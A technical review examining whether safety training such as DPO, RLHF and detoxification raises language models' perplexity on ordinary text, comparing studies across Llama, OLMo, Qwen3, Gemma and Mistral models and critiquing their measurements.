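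Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of an example answer equal weight in the loss. Fu and colleagues argue that this spreads updates over the whole answer and disturbs general reasoning. They instead have the model write its own answers and train it to match, token by token, a copy of itself that has been given safety instructions. In five models, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The result fits their explanation, but the two methods differ in more than where the updates fall. *SafeSteer* (2026) raises a similar concern that a safety loss over the whole vocabulary also shifts the probabilities of tokens that general ability depends on.

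Safety training could raise perplexity through late tokens even though their gradients are weak. A long answer has hundreds of late tokens, and many small updates can add up.

### Why the KL penalty offers limited protection

In most RLHF implementations as of 2026, the KL penalty measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point on text it generates during training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For example, *Safe RLHF* (2023), a recipe that trains separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, penalizes each token of a sampled answer by $\beta$ times the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and starting models give it. The drift that raises held-out perplexity occurs on text the model did not generate, so this penalty does not measure it directly.

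On average, the training penalty applies to $D_{KL}(q \parallel q_0)$, where $q$ is the new model and $q_0$ the old one, whereas the rise in log-loss for a good starting model is close to $D_{KL}(q_0 \parallel q)$. The penalty is large when the new model often writes things the old one considered unlikely, but small when it stops writing things the old one considered likely, because those things no longer appear in the samples. They still appear in real text, where each one adds to the log-loss.

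In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens, the penalty levels off at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, as training pushes the second token's probability towards zero, while log-loss rises without limit.

| Second token's probability after training | RLHF penalty, before multiplying by β (nats) | Rise in log-loss on real text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

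*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out the RLHF objective with the penalty in each direction. Reversing it changes the ideal solution from $q_0 e^{r/\beta}/Z$ to

$$q(y) = \frac{\beta\, q_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Low rewards then reduce probability much more gently. If 1% of answers are toxic and have a reward $10\beta$ below the rest, the usual penalty lets their probability fall by a factor of about 22,000. The reversed penalty lets it fall by a factor of about 11.

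Reversing the penalty would not by itself protect ordinary documents, because it would still apply only to answers to prompts. A model could stay close to the starting model on those answers and drift on Wikipedia articles without increasing the penalty. But the penalty may protect other text indirectly. If forgetting increases with divergence on the training task, as it did in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, keeping answers close to the starting model should also reduce damage elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning usually lacks even this indirect protection, because its loss doesn't compare the model with the starting model.

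### Removing the starting model from the penalty

An experiment by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, shows how much the usual penalty does for the text a model writes. They wanted models to reflect the full range of human preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a model should give the two answers in roughly those proportions. Ordinary RLHF doesn't do this, because its ideal solution multiplies the effect of the reward by the starting model's own probabilities, including any bias in them. Xiao and colleagues therefore replaced the KL penalty with a term that doesn't mention the starting model:

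$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \text{with the solution} \quad \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

With OPT-1.3B, this objective produced a perplexity of 2343.56, compared with 7.24 with the ordinary KL penalty. With Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48. One sample from the Llama model trained with this objective repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times.

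Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is the enormous number of possible answers. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ different answers of ten tokens, almost all of them meaningless. The reward model was trained on sensible answers and may not score nonsense low enough. Suppose there are a billion sensible answers, each with a reward 10 points higher than any meaningless one. Each sensible answer is then about 22,000 times as probable as a meaningless one, but all the sensible answers together receive only about $2 \times 10^{-34}$ of the total probability. In ordinary RLHF, the factor $q_0$ removes this problem, because the starting model already gives nonsense a tiny probability.

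These are output perplexities, so they don't show how well the models would predict Wikipedia. The new objective also rewards high output perplexity directly, because it adds to the reward the average of $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ over a model's own answers, which is their total log-loss. The Llama result may understate the damage, since repeated words are easy to predict.

Results from a second version of the method support the suspected cause. This version keeps the new term for answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability and restores the KL penalty for the rest. At one setting of the reward's scale, it gave OPT-1.3B a perplexity between 7.08 and 7.82, compared with 6.81 for ordinary RLHF. At larger values of $\beta$, perplexity was less consistent and reached 20.82 at worst.

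Korbak and colleagues show that if the penalty were removed and not replaced, the ideal model would put all its probability on the text with the highest reward. The perplexity of its own output would be 1, and its log-loss on any other text would be infinite.

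## Do chat models predict ordinary text worse than their base models?

Chat models predict ordinary text worse than their base models in nearly every direct comparison. Across several Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, post-training multiplied held-out perplexity by between 1.24 and 1.78. These figures show the effect of post-training as a whole, which includes a lot of training besides safety training.

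### Nine kinds of text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared Llama 2 with two chat models built on it, Meta's Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2, and compared OLMo with its RLHF version. They used nine text datasets: three similar to pre-training data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two of news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models were developed, one of instructions with answers, and three of conversations with assistants, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

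The chat models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine sets of text. The result on the new articles matters because neither model could have memorised them. On Wikipedia, a chat model might score worse only because it had forgotten passages that its base model had memorised.

The result on conversations is more surprising, since chat models train on similar material. This may be because these datasets contain replies by many different writers and models. A chat model that has learned one way of being helpful may give low probability to replies that are helpful in other ways.

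Li and colleagues then trained both the base and the chat models further on text from each collection to see whether the damage was superficial. The chat models still predicted the text worse than the base models, even for the conversations.

*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports a slight rise in perplexity after instruction tuning and attributes it to test texts that lack the chat template. The missing template may well contribute to the rise in other models too. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Llama 2 and OLMo, because the retrained chat models had just trained on plain articles and so had a chance to adapt to text without it.

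### Ranking the next word

A model can have a high perplexity even if it ranks the candidates for the next word correctly. Suppose training doubles every difference between the model's raw scores. The order of the candidates stays the same, but the model gives more probability to its first choice, so its loss is usually larger when that choice is wrong. Halving the scores would restore the original loss.

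To test for this, Li and colleagues used the Shannon game, which ignores probabilities and counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. They ran it on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the model predicts the last word.

| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B chat | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
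| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The chat versions made 31% more wrong guesses at 7B and 40% more at 70B, so overconfidence alone can't explain their higher perplexity. The 7B chat model missed the right word much more often than its base model. The 70B chat model missed it about as often as its base model, but ranked it further down when it did. The one-percentage-point difference in exact matches at 70B is probably noise, since the 70B base model scored slightly below the 7B base model.

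This result covers one dataset and one model family, and predicting the last word of a story is a narrow task. A few words that the model ranks very low can also greatly raise the average number of guesses.

### Is there a trade-off between predicting and acting?

Li and colleagues argue that perplexity rises because chat models concentrate probability on text that they can predict themselves. When the chat models continued their own output, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The chat models also had lower perplexity than the base models on their own output, although they had higher perplexity on existing text.

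The concentration shows up as repetition across answers. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from each model. For a typical prompt, the chat model's most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of its answers. Many answers followed the same outline, with identical phrases, which they call anchor spans, in the same order and more varied text between them. The base models' answers showed no such outline, even with sampling settings that made the overall variety of phrases similar.

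*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that post-trained models write less like humans than base models do. Given the same human-written openings, the post-trained models wrote continuations that shared less wording with a large collection of human text.

The argument that the trade-off is fundamental starts from the fact that the opening of a document rarely determines the rest, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over all the ways the document might continue. But a model writing a long answer samples one token at a time, and a single bad token can lead to more because it becomes part of the context for later tokens. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being incoherent, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one incoherent token.

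Planning also requires some control over what happens next, because there is no point in choosing between actions that all lead to the same random mix of outcomes. A model that can rely on its own future output can plan a long answer, and anchor spans give it familiar points to aim for. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with fixed capacity must give up some of its ability to predict arbitrary text to act well.

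This account plausibly explains why chat models write predictable answers. It explains less convincingly why they predict news articles worse, because a flexible enough model could write decisive answers and still predict articles as well as before. The measurements suggest that chat models treat the two tasks differently to some extent. Their predictions became much narrower only on their own output. On human text, they gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so their higher perplexity there doesn't come simply from applying the same narrow distribution everywhere. Some probability has moved to the wrong tokens, as the Shannon game also suggests, and interference through shared weights could cause this.

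The argument that models have fixed capacity could fill this gap, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models were short of capacity. They tested few models and describe the trade-off as a proposal. As a remedy, they suggest a system that uses a base model to predict and a chat model to act.

### The size of the rise in Llama 2 and OLMo 2

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured perplexity on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text that includes web pages, code, academic papers, books and Wikipedia. They calculated it per word, so the ratios for the two families are comparable even though their tokenisers differ.

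| Model | Perplexity per word | Ratio to 7B base | Change in log-loss per word (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.856 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.911 | 1.41 | +0.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.773 | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.803 | 1 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 12.762 | 1.30 | +0.26 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.756 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

In Llama 2, the 13B base model's loss was about 0.12 nats per word lower than the 7B base model's, and post-training raised the loss by almost three times that much. In OLMo 2, post-training raised the loss by a little over twice as much as the larger size reduced it.

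The base models of the two families predict text almost equally well, so the difference between 1.41 and 1.30 probably comes from post-training. This difference doesn't show that Llama 2 is the more fragile family, because Meta and the Allen Institute for AI used different data and methods. Dolma is a pre-training collection, so the models may have seen some of the text during training. If post-training weakens memorised passages more than other text, these ratios overstate the rise in perplexity on new documents.

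An average over 80 million words can hide large differences between kinds of text. To find these differences, Tjuatja and Neubig described each word by its context and the probabilities the two models gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such descriptions into a small number of recurring features, and kept the features on which the models clearly differed. Another language model labelled the groups of words that shared these features, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor labels.

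Of the 26 features that distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, the chat model was better at 17, including several features of narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions. The base model was better at details of sources and archive formatting. In OLMo 2, the DPO version was better at set phrases such as "have a word with", while the base model was better at some names and specialised words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish. In both families, the post-trained model predicted conversational phrases better.

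These results are compatible with the higher average perplexity, because the number of features does not reflect how many words each one covers. If the chat model's loss were 0.2 nats lower on a tenth of the words and 0.4 nats higher on the rest, its average loss would still be 0.34 nats higher. The method also finds groups of recognisably related words, so it would miss a small increase in loss spread over unrelated words. The number of features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. The results do show that post-training can improve a model's predictions of some existing text, even while its average gets worse.

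### Partial recovery after further training

Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, found a similar rise on WikiText-103. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 12.66 and its chat version 17.04, a ratio of 1.35. These figures are probably per token. If so, the ratio per word would be larger, because many words contain more than one token.

Brown and McIlroy wanted to stop models from changing their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. They fine-tuned both models on about 12,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. One version of the training removed information about the order of the options, and a control version used ordinary questions. They measured perplexity on WikiText-103 to check that the training had done no wider harm.

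| Model | Before | After order-free training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.66 | 12.76 | 12.81 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.04 | 15.36 | 15.85 |

The base model got very slightly worse, as expected after training on other text. The chat model improved, although the training data contained no WikiText articles. In log-loss, the order-free version closed about 35% of the original gap between the two models, and the control about 24%. Brown and McIlroy suggest that the training may have undone some of the instruction tuning.

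This is compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that retraining doesn't restore a chat model, because the two experiments involved different comparisons. Li and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same further training and compared them afterwards. The chat model could improve a great deal and still do worse than the base model, because the base model could improve too. In the multiple-choice experiment, the chat model's perplexity also remained higher than the base model's, at 15.36 against 12.76.

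Together, the two results suggest that part of the rise in perplexity is easy to reverse and part is more persistent. The easily reversed part may be a general tendency to write like an assistant, which almost any different training weakens. It is less clear what the persistent part is. Li and colleagues claim only that recovering the lost ability is not trivial, and longer training might close more of the gap.

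### Newer model families

The clearest figures for a recent family come from research on quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested base and post-trained Qwen3 models on WikiText-2 and part of C4, a collection of web pages, in segments of 2,048 tokens. They also tested every model before compressing it, which allows a direct comparison between the base and post-trained versions.

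| Qwen3 model | WikiText-2: base | Post-trained | Ratio | C4: base | Post-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12.7 | 20.9 | 1.65 | 17.1 | 25.4 | 1.49 |
| 1.7B | 9.39 | 16.7 | 1.78 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 1.43 |
| 4B | 7.90 | 13.7 | 1.73 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 1.43 |
| 8B | 6.99 | 9.71 | 1.39 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 1.28 |
| 14B | 6.38 | 8.64 | 1.35 | 9.68 | 12.0 | 1.24 |

The Qwen models had higher perplexity after post-training at every size, on both WikiText-2 and C4. On WikiText-2, the post-trained 14B model had higher perplexity than the 4B base model. A missing beginning-of-sequence token can't explain the increase, because Qwen models don't use one. The increase was larger on WikiText-2 than on C4 at every size, so a single ratio can't describe the effect of post-training on a model.

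*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) separately measured the post-trained 8B model's perplexity at 9.73 on WikiText-2 and 13.55 on C4, close to the figures in the table. The model names are easy to confuse. *ParoQuant* (2025) identifies Qwen3-8B as the post-trained model and Qwen3-8B-Base as the pre-trained one. Mistaking Qwen3-8B for a base model would mean using a baseline perplexity that post-training had already raised.

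For Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, less direct evidence comes from fiction. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) used short stories of up to 4,096 tokens from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. At each point in a story, Sui measured the model's log-loss on the author's next sentence and on a continuation of the same length written by the model. The table gives the median ratio of the first loss to the second for the *New Yorker* stories. A higher ratio means that the human writing was harder for the model to predict, relative to the model's own writing.

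| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.15 | 3.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

The base models are nearly identical on this measure, but the chat models differ. The ratio rose sharply in OLMo, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but barely changed in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. Sui takes these two exceptions as evidence that the widening gap results from design choices and is therefore avoidable.

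But these ratios are not perplexity ratios, and they combine two effects that a fair comparison must separate. A ratio can rise because the model predicts human text worse, because its own text has become more predictable, or both. Log-loss on the model's own text fell in 9 of the 11 families and sizes that Sui compared, so the second effect accounts for at least some of the increase. A stable ratio also doesn't show that a model predicts human text as well as before, since both losses could have risen together.

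The loss on human text can be estimated from the published medians of the ratio and the difference between the two losses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the *New Yorker* stories, this gives about 2.5 nats, but a direct measurement in the same paper gave 3.11. An error of that size could hide the effect of post-training.

The software also reported exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When the actual next token was not among them, Sui substituted a value based on the twentieth token. This probably understates the loss on human text, and the substituted value changes if post-training narrows a model's distribution.

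OLMo 3 is the best model family for finding out which stage of post-training raises perplexity. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), OLMo 3's developers have released versions from each stage (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning), whereas no intermediate versions of the Qwen3 chat models are available. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 versions of the 7B model, including six that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Measuring the perplexity of all 13 on the same held-out text would show how much each kind of training adds.

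### Why these comparisons can't isolate safety

None of these comparisons shows how much of the rise comes from safety training rather than other training. For example, the supervised stage of OLMo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million examples, some of which taught the model to call external functions. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. Any of this training could change how a model predicts a Wikipedia article.

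Even perplexity figures for each training stage would show the effects of training methods, not of safety training specifically. If the supervised examples mix refusals with recipes and code, a rise in perplexity after that stage could come from any of them. A direct test would compare two models with the same post-training, except that one had no safety data. Touvron and colleagues trained a series of Llama 2 models that would allow this comparison, but scored them with reward models instead of log-loss. Another approach is to apply a single safety method to a base model, as Yang and colleagues did with DPO.

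Safety training could raise perplexity by more than the total rise, because other parts of post-training could lower it, as the multiple-choice questions did for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For example, if a safety stage added 0.4 nats and a later stage removed 0.1, comparing the base model with the finished chat model would show a rise of only 0.3.

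## What does the same safety training do to different families?

Yang and colleagues used the same data to apply DPO to base models from four families, and perplexity rose by between 7% and 112%. The families may well differ in how easily safety training disturbs them, but the four models didn't receive quite the same training, and one of the starting perplexities looks wrong.

### Four models and one set of pairs

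Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built the training pairs for an earlier study of GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B, using sentences from WikiText-2 as prompts. They generated the preferred continuation of each prompt with GPT-2 Medium, taking the most probable token at each step. For the rejected continuation, they used a steering method called PPLM to push the activations towards toxic language during generation. This produced 24,576 pairs of neutral and toxic continuations.

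Yang and colleagues used these pairs to train GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text, then scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with the Detoxify classifier. They measured log-loss on WikiText-2.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Log-loss before | Log-loss after | Perplexity ratio |
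|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 3.08 | 3.15 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 1.94 | 2.69 | 2.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 4.61 | 5.15 | 1.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 1.76 | 2.01 | 1.28 |

Toxicity fell by about half or more in every model, but perplexity did not rise more in the models where toxicity fell more. GPT-2's toxicity fell the most, by 0.335, and its log-loss rose the least. Llama's toxicity fell by 0.255, but its log-loss rose more than ten times as much as GPT-2's. For each 0.1 drop in toxicity, log-loss rose by 0.02 nats in GPT-2 and 0.29 nats in Llama. An appendix table gives Mistral's final toxicity as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but the pattern holds with either figure.

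### What changed inside the models

Most of a language model's weights are in its feed-forward layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes an activation from the text so far, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's internal representation:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, part of the model's weights. Some value vectors make swear words more likely. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left these vectors almost unchanged in GPT-2 and Llama 2. Nearly every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. In GPT-2, many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal representation, and the most toxic neurons then activated less.

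Yang and colleagues tested how much of the fall in toxicity these neurons explain. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and only about 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma.

The rest came from small shifts across the feed-forward layers. To measure them, Yang and colleagues calculated how far each neuron pushed the representation in a toxic direction before and after training. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less in that direction after DPO, and the others pushed more. The shifts had almost no correlation with how toxic each neuron's value vector was, and Yang and colleagues describe them as largely random. Both teams suggest that the KL penalty causes this pattern by discouraging large changes to any one part of the model.

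The size of the activation shifts doesn't explain the differences in perplexity. Activations moved by an average of 0.66% in Llama and 16.71% in Mistral, yet log-loss rose three times as much in Llama. One reason may be that the researchers measured activations on prompts that elicit toxic text, and the shifts could be different on Wikipedia articles.

A further experiment offers some evidence about which shifts matter for perplexity. As before, Yang and colleagues took the models that had not undergone DPO and set groups of neurons to their average activations after DPO. The two groups were all the neurons that had become less toxic and all those that had become more toxic.

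| Model | Log-loss before | After DPO | Less toxic neurons set | More toxic neurons set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.08 | 3.15 | 3.08 | 6.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 2.69 | 1.94 | 2.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.61 | 5.15 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 2.01 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Setting the less toxic neurons reproduced most or all of DPO's reduction in toxicity and left log-loss almost unchanged in all four models. In Llama, setting the more toxic neurons reproduced nearly all of the rise in log-loss. This suggests that the rise in Llama was a side effect and the model could have become less toxic without it. The explanation doesn't apply to Gemma and Mistral, where setting either group didn't raise log-loss. In GPT-2, setting the more toxic neurons raised log-loss far more than DPO did.

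These figures warrant some caution because it is surprising that log-loss stayed the same to two decimal places in GPT-2 and Llama. Activations normally vary from token to token, so fixing half of a model's neurons at constant values should badly damage its predictions.

A simpler experiment on GPT-2 by Lee and colleagues supports the same idea. After DPO, they multiplied by ten the weights that control how strongly seven toxic neurons activate. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its original 0.453. Perplexity barely changed, from 23.34 to 23.30, and remained above the 21.7 measured before DPO. This is what one would expect if DPO raised perplexity by interfering with other predictions rather than by making the model avoid toxic words.

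### Is the comparison fair?

Yang and colleagues' GPT-2 results suggest that they measured held-out perplexity on WikiText-2, although they describe their measure as the average negative log-likelihood of "generated tokens", which could literally mean output perplexity. Lee and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 as 21.7 before DPO and 23.34 after it. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.08 and 3.15, the same figures that Yang and colleagues give.

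Gemma's starting log-loss of 4.61 is much harder to believe. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 100, whereas GPT-2 Medium, an older model with less than a fifth as many parameters, had a perplexity of 22 on the same text. Different tokenisers probably don't explain the gap. Gemma's tokeniser would have to produce a third fewer tokens than GPT-2's for the two models even to predict the text equally well.

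Yang and colleagues also had the models continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and calculated an F1 score, which measures how many words a continuation shares with the real one. Gemma scored 0.231 before safety training, the highest of the four models in the main results. The model was evidently working, so the perplexity measurement was probably wrong. A missing beginning-of-sequence token would produce this kind of error in a Gemma model. Until someone repeats the measurement, the ratio of 1.72 is weak evidence of how Gemma responds to safety training.

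Llama's perplexity more than doubled, but its F1 score fell only from 0.225 to 0.221. Both results can be correct, because F1 depends on the words a model generates and not on the probabilities it assigns to all the others. But one might still expect a model whose perplexity had doubled to write noticeably different continuations.

#### The training data

WikiText-2 supplied both the training prompts and the test text, which could make the rise look smaller than it would be on other text. But the overlap is limited to the prompts, which DPO doesn't train a model to predict. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations.

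The overlap could also bias the result in the other direction, because training only in contexts that resemble Wikipedia may have disturbed predictions there more than in fiction or code. DPO can also reduce its loss while making both the preferred and the toxic continuation less likely, as long as the toxic one's probability falls further. Measuring the same models on a different corpus would show which effect is larger.

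Using the same pairs for every model creates another problem. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations by always choosing the most probable token, which tends to make text repetitive. GPT-2 was therefore trained to favour text it would have written anyway, while the other three models were trained to favour a weaker model's output. Training a stronger model this way might make it worse at predicting well-written articles, which would help explain why GPT-2's perplexity rose the least.

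#### The training settings

All four models had the same $\beta$ of 0.1, but other settings varied. Yang and colleagues added a separate KL penalty to the usual DPO loss and chose its weight for each model, from 0.02 to 0.1, to keep perplexity and F1 close to their starting values. The reported perplexity rises therefore occurred despite this penalty, and they partly reflect how well it worked for each model.

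Training also stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, which can happen at different points for different models. In the earlier study, GPT-2 stopped after about 6,700 pairs, or 27% of the data. Yang and colleagues report one result for each model, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary across repeated runs.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, may matter most. Yang and colleagues list a rate of $10^{-5}$ for every model, ten times the rate that Lee and colleagues used. Yet their GPT-2 results match those of Lee and colleagues exactly, in both perplexity and F1. Separate training runs at such different rates would be unlikely to agree so closely. If Yang and colleagues reused the original GPT-2 model, it was trained at a lower rate than the other three, so its small rise in perplexity is not evidence that the GPT-2 family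 is more robust.

The earlier results for Llama 2 make this possibility more important. Lee and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B on the same pairs at the lower learning rate raised its perplexity from 6.095 to 6.587, a ratio of 1.08. GPT-2, which is from a different family and about one-twentieth the size, also had a ratio of 1.08 after the same training in that study (the 1.07 in the table above comes from rounded logarithms).

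Log-loss rose by 0.08 nats in Llama-2-7B and 0.75 nats in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models trained on the GPT-2 text, which counts against blaming that text for the whole rise in Llama 3.1. The newer generation may be more fragile, or the higher learning rate may have caused the larger rise, but we can't tell which from these two studies. Llama 2's F1 score, however, fell from 0.227 to 0.194, a much larger drop than Llama 3.1's, which suggests that Llama 2's writing changed more.

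The most informative comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, and their feed-forward layers have the same dimensions and activation function, but Llama's perplexity ratio was 2.12 and Mistral's was 1.28. Differences in tokenisation can't fully explain this gap, because Mistral's tokeniser would have to produce three times as many tokens as Llama's for the total loss on the text to rise equally, and tokenisers for English don't differ nearly that much. However, each model had only one run, and their KL weights were chosen separately, so the gap could still come from the training rather than from the models.

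### Detoxification across languages

*Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, using multilingual models. The researchers fine-tuned mT5-large, BLOOM-7B1 and two Aya models on 300 polite, neutral rewrites of toxic sentences in one language, then tested them in seven languages. The training data had no rejected examples, so the models learned only to imitate neutral text.

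Beniwal and colleagues report changes in perplexity instead of final values, and a negative change means that perplexity rose. They define the change in toxicity as the value before training minus the value after it, and they must have used the same rule for perplexity. One starting value is 13.72 and the change is −90.50. Adding the two would give a negative perplexity, which is impossible, whereas subtracting the change gives 104.22.

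The tables also have a labelling error, as their columns leave out Chinese and include "am", the usual code for Amharic, which was not one of the seven languages. This makes the figures for individual test languages unreliable, but not the averages across them. The table below converts those averages into perplexity after training, measured on neutral test sentences.

| Training language | Aya Expanse 8B | Aya 23 8B | mT5-large | BLOOM-7B1 |
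|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0 | 26.5 | 69.8 | 78.0 |
| Arabic | 29.6 | 23.9 | 109.7 | 9.8 |
| German | 24.0 | 28.3 | 111.9 | 28.0 |
| English | 41.1 | 37.3 | 105.2 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 123.0 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 15.0 |
| Hindi | 35.3 | 28.0 | 109.6 | 8.3 |
| Russian | 35.1 | 28.7 | 95.5 | 115.6 |
| Chinese | 32.9 | 28.3 | 85.9 | 3.7 |

Perplexity rose in mT5 whichever training language the researchers used. In BLOOM it fell sharply for every language except Russian. Perplexity in the Aya models changed little with some languages and a lot with others, and Spanish raised it most in both models.

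As in the DPO experiment, the reduction in toxicity doesn't predict the change in perplexity. On prompts made from the toxic versions of the training sentences, Spanish training lowered Aya Expanse's average toxicity by 10.4 points and German training by 9.3. But perplexity on neutral sentences rose to 123.0 after the Spanish training and fell to 24.0 after the German training.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the families. In one column, BLOOM's starting perplexity was 2,259 on one set of sentences, 114 on another and 49 on a third. A few badly predicted sentences can dominate the average and produce such differences, so BLOOM's apparent improvement may mean only that training fixed its worst predictions.

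The models also had different starting points. The Aya models already had instruction training, BLOOM did not, and mT5 originally learned to fill gaps in text rather than continue it. Beniwal and colleagues prompted the models to complete each sentence, but they don't specify whether they measured the perplexity of the sentence or of the completion. If they measured the completion, the table shows output perplexity, and BLOOM's low values could be a sign of repetition.

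### Training models to refuse

Both experiments trained models to avoid toxic language. Most safety training for chat models also teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, which could affect perplexity quite differently. A toxicity pair changes how a model continues an ordinary sentence, whereas a refusal example changes how it replies to a request. If refusal training mostly changes the first few words of the reply, as Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2 and Gemma, it might raise perplexity on articles less than toxicity training does.

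There is little direct evidence. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) applies refusal training to a suitable range of models, including several sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. It aims to stop models from refusing harmless requests, and compares training with and without a written rationale for each answer. It reports safety, unnecessary refusals and general performance, but not held-out perplexity. Llama-2-13B's general performance scores were almost identical with and without rationales. Stable scores wouldn't rule out a rise in perplexity, since Llama 3.1's perplexity doubled in the DPO experiment while its F1 score barely changed.

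*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports perplexity for versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on different datasets. It compares the perplexity of each version's answers to safety questions with how often those answers were harmful, which helps identify models that seem safe only because their answers are incoherent. But these results can't show how learning to refuse affects a model's predictions of ordinary text, because the perplexity is that of the models' own answers and the fine-tuning was not refusal training.

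## What do direct edits to weights and activations do?

Direct edits can reduce toxic output while raising held-out perplexity by 10% or less, if they change the right part of the model by the right amount. However, one edit to the wrong part tripled GPT-2 Medium's held-out perplexity, and one that was too strong multiplied Falcon-7B's output perplexity by 26. The model family with the largest increase varies by edit.

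DPO shifted activations throughout the model, and much of the rise in Llama 3.1's perplexity looked like a side effect. Direct editing is instead an attempt to find the part of the model that produces toxic language and change only that part.

### How ProFS works

ProFS, short for projection filter for subspaces, edits weights without any gradient training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, applied it to five models using 500 of the toxic and neutral text pairs that Lee and colleagues had built for DPO. The method treats a concept as a direction in the space of a model's activations. For a toxic text and its neutral partner, it assumes that the internal representations have this form:

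$$x^+ = a^+\mu + Bf + Cg + u^+, \qquad x^- = a^-\mu + Cg + u^-$$

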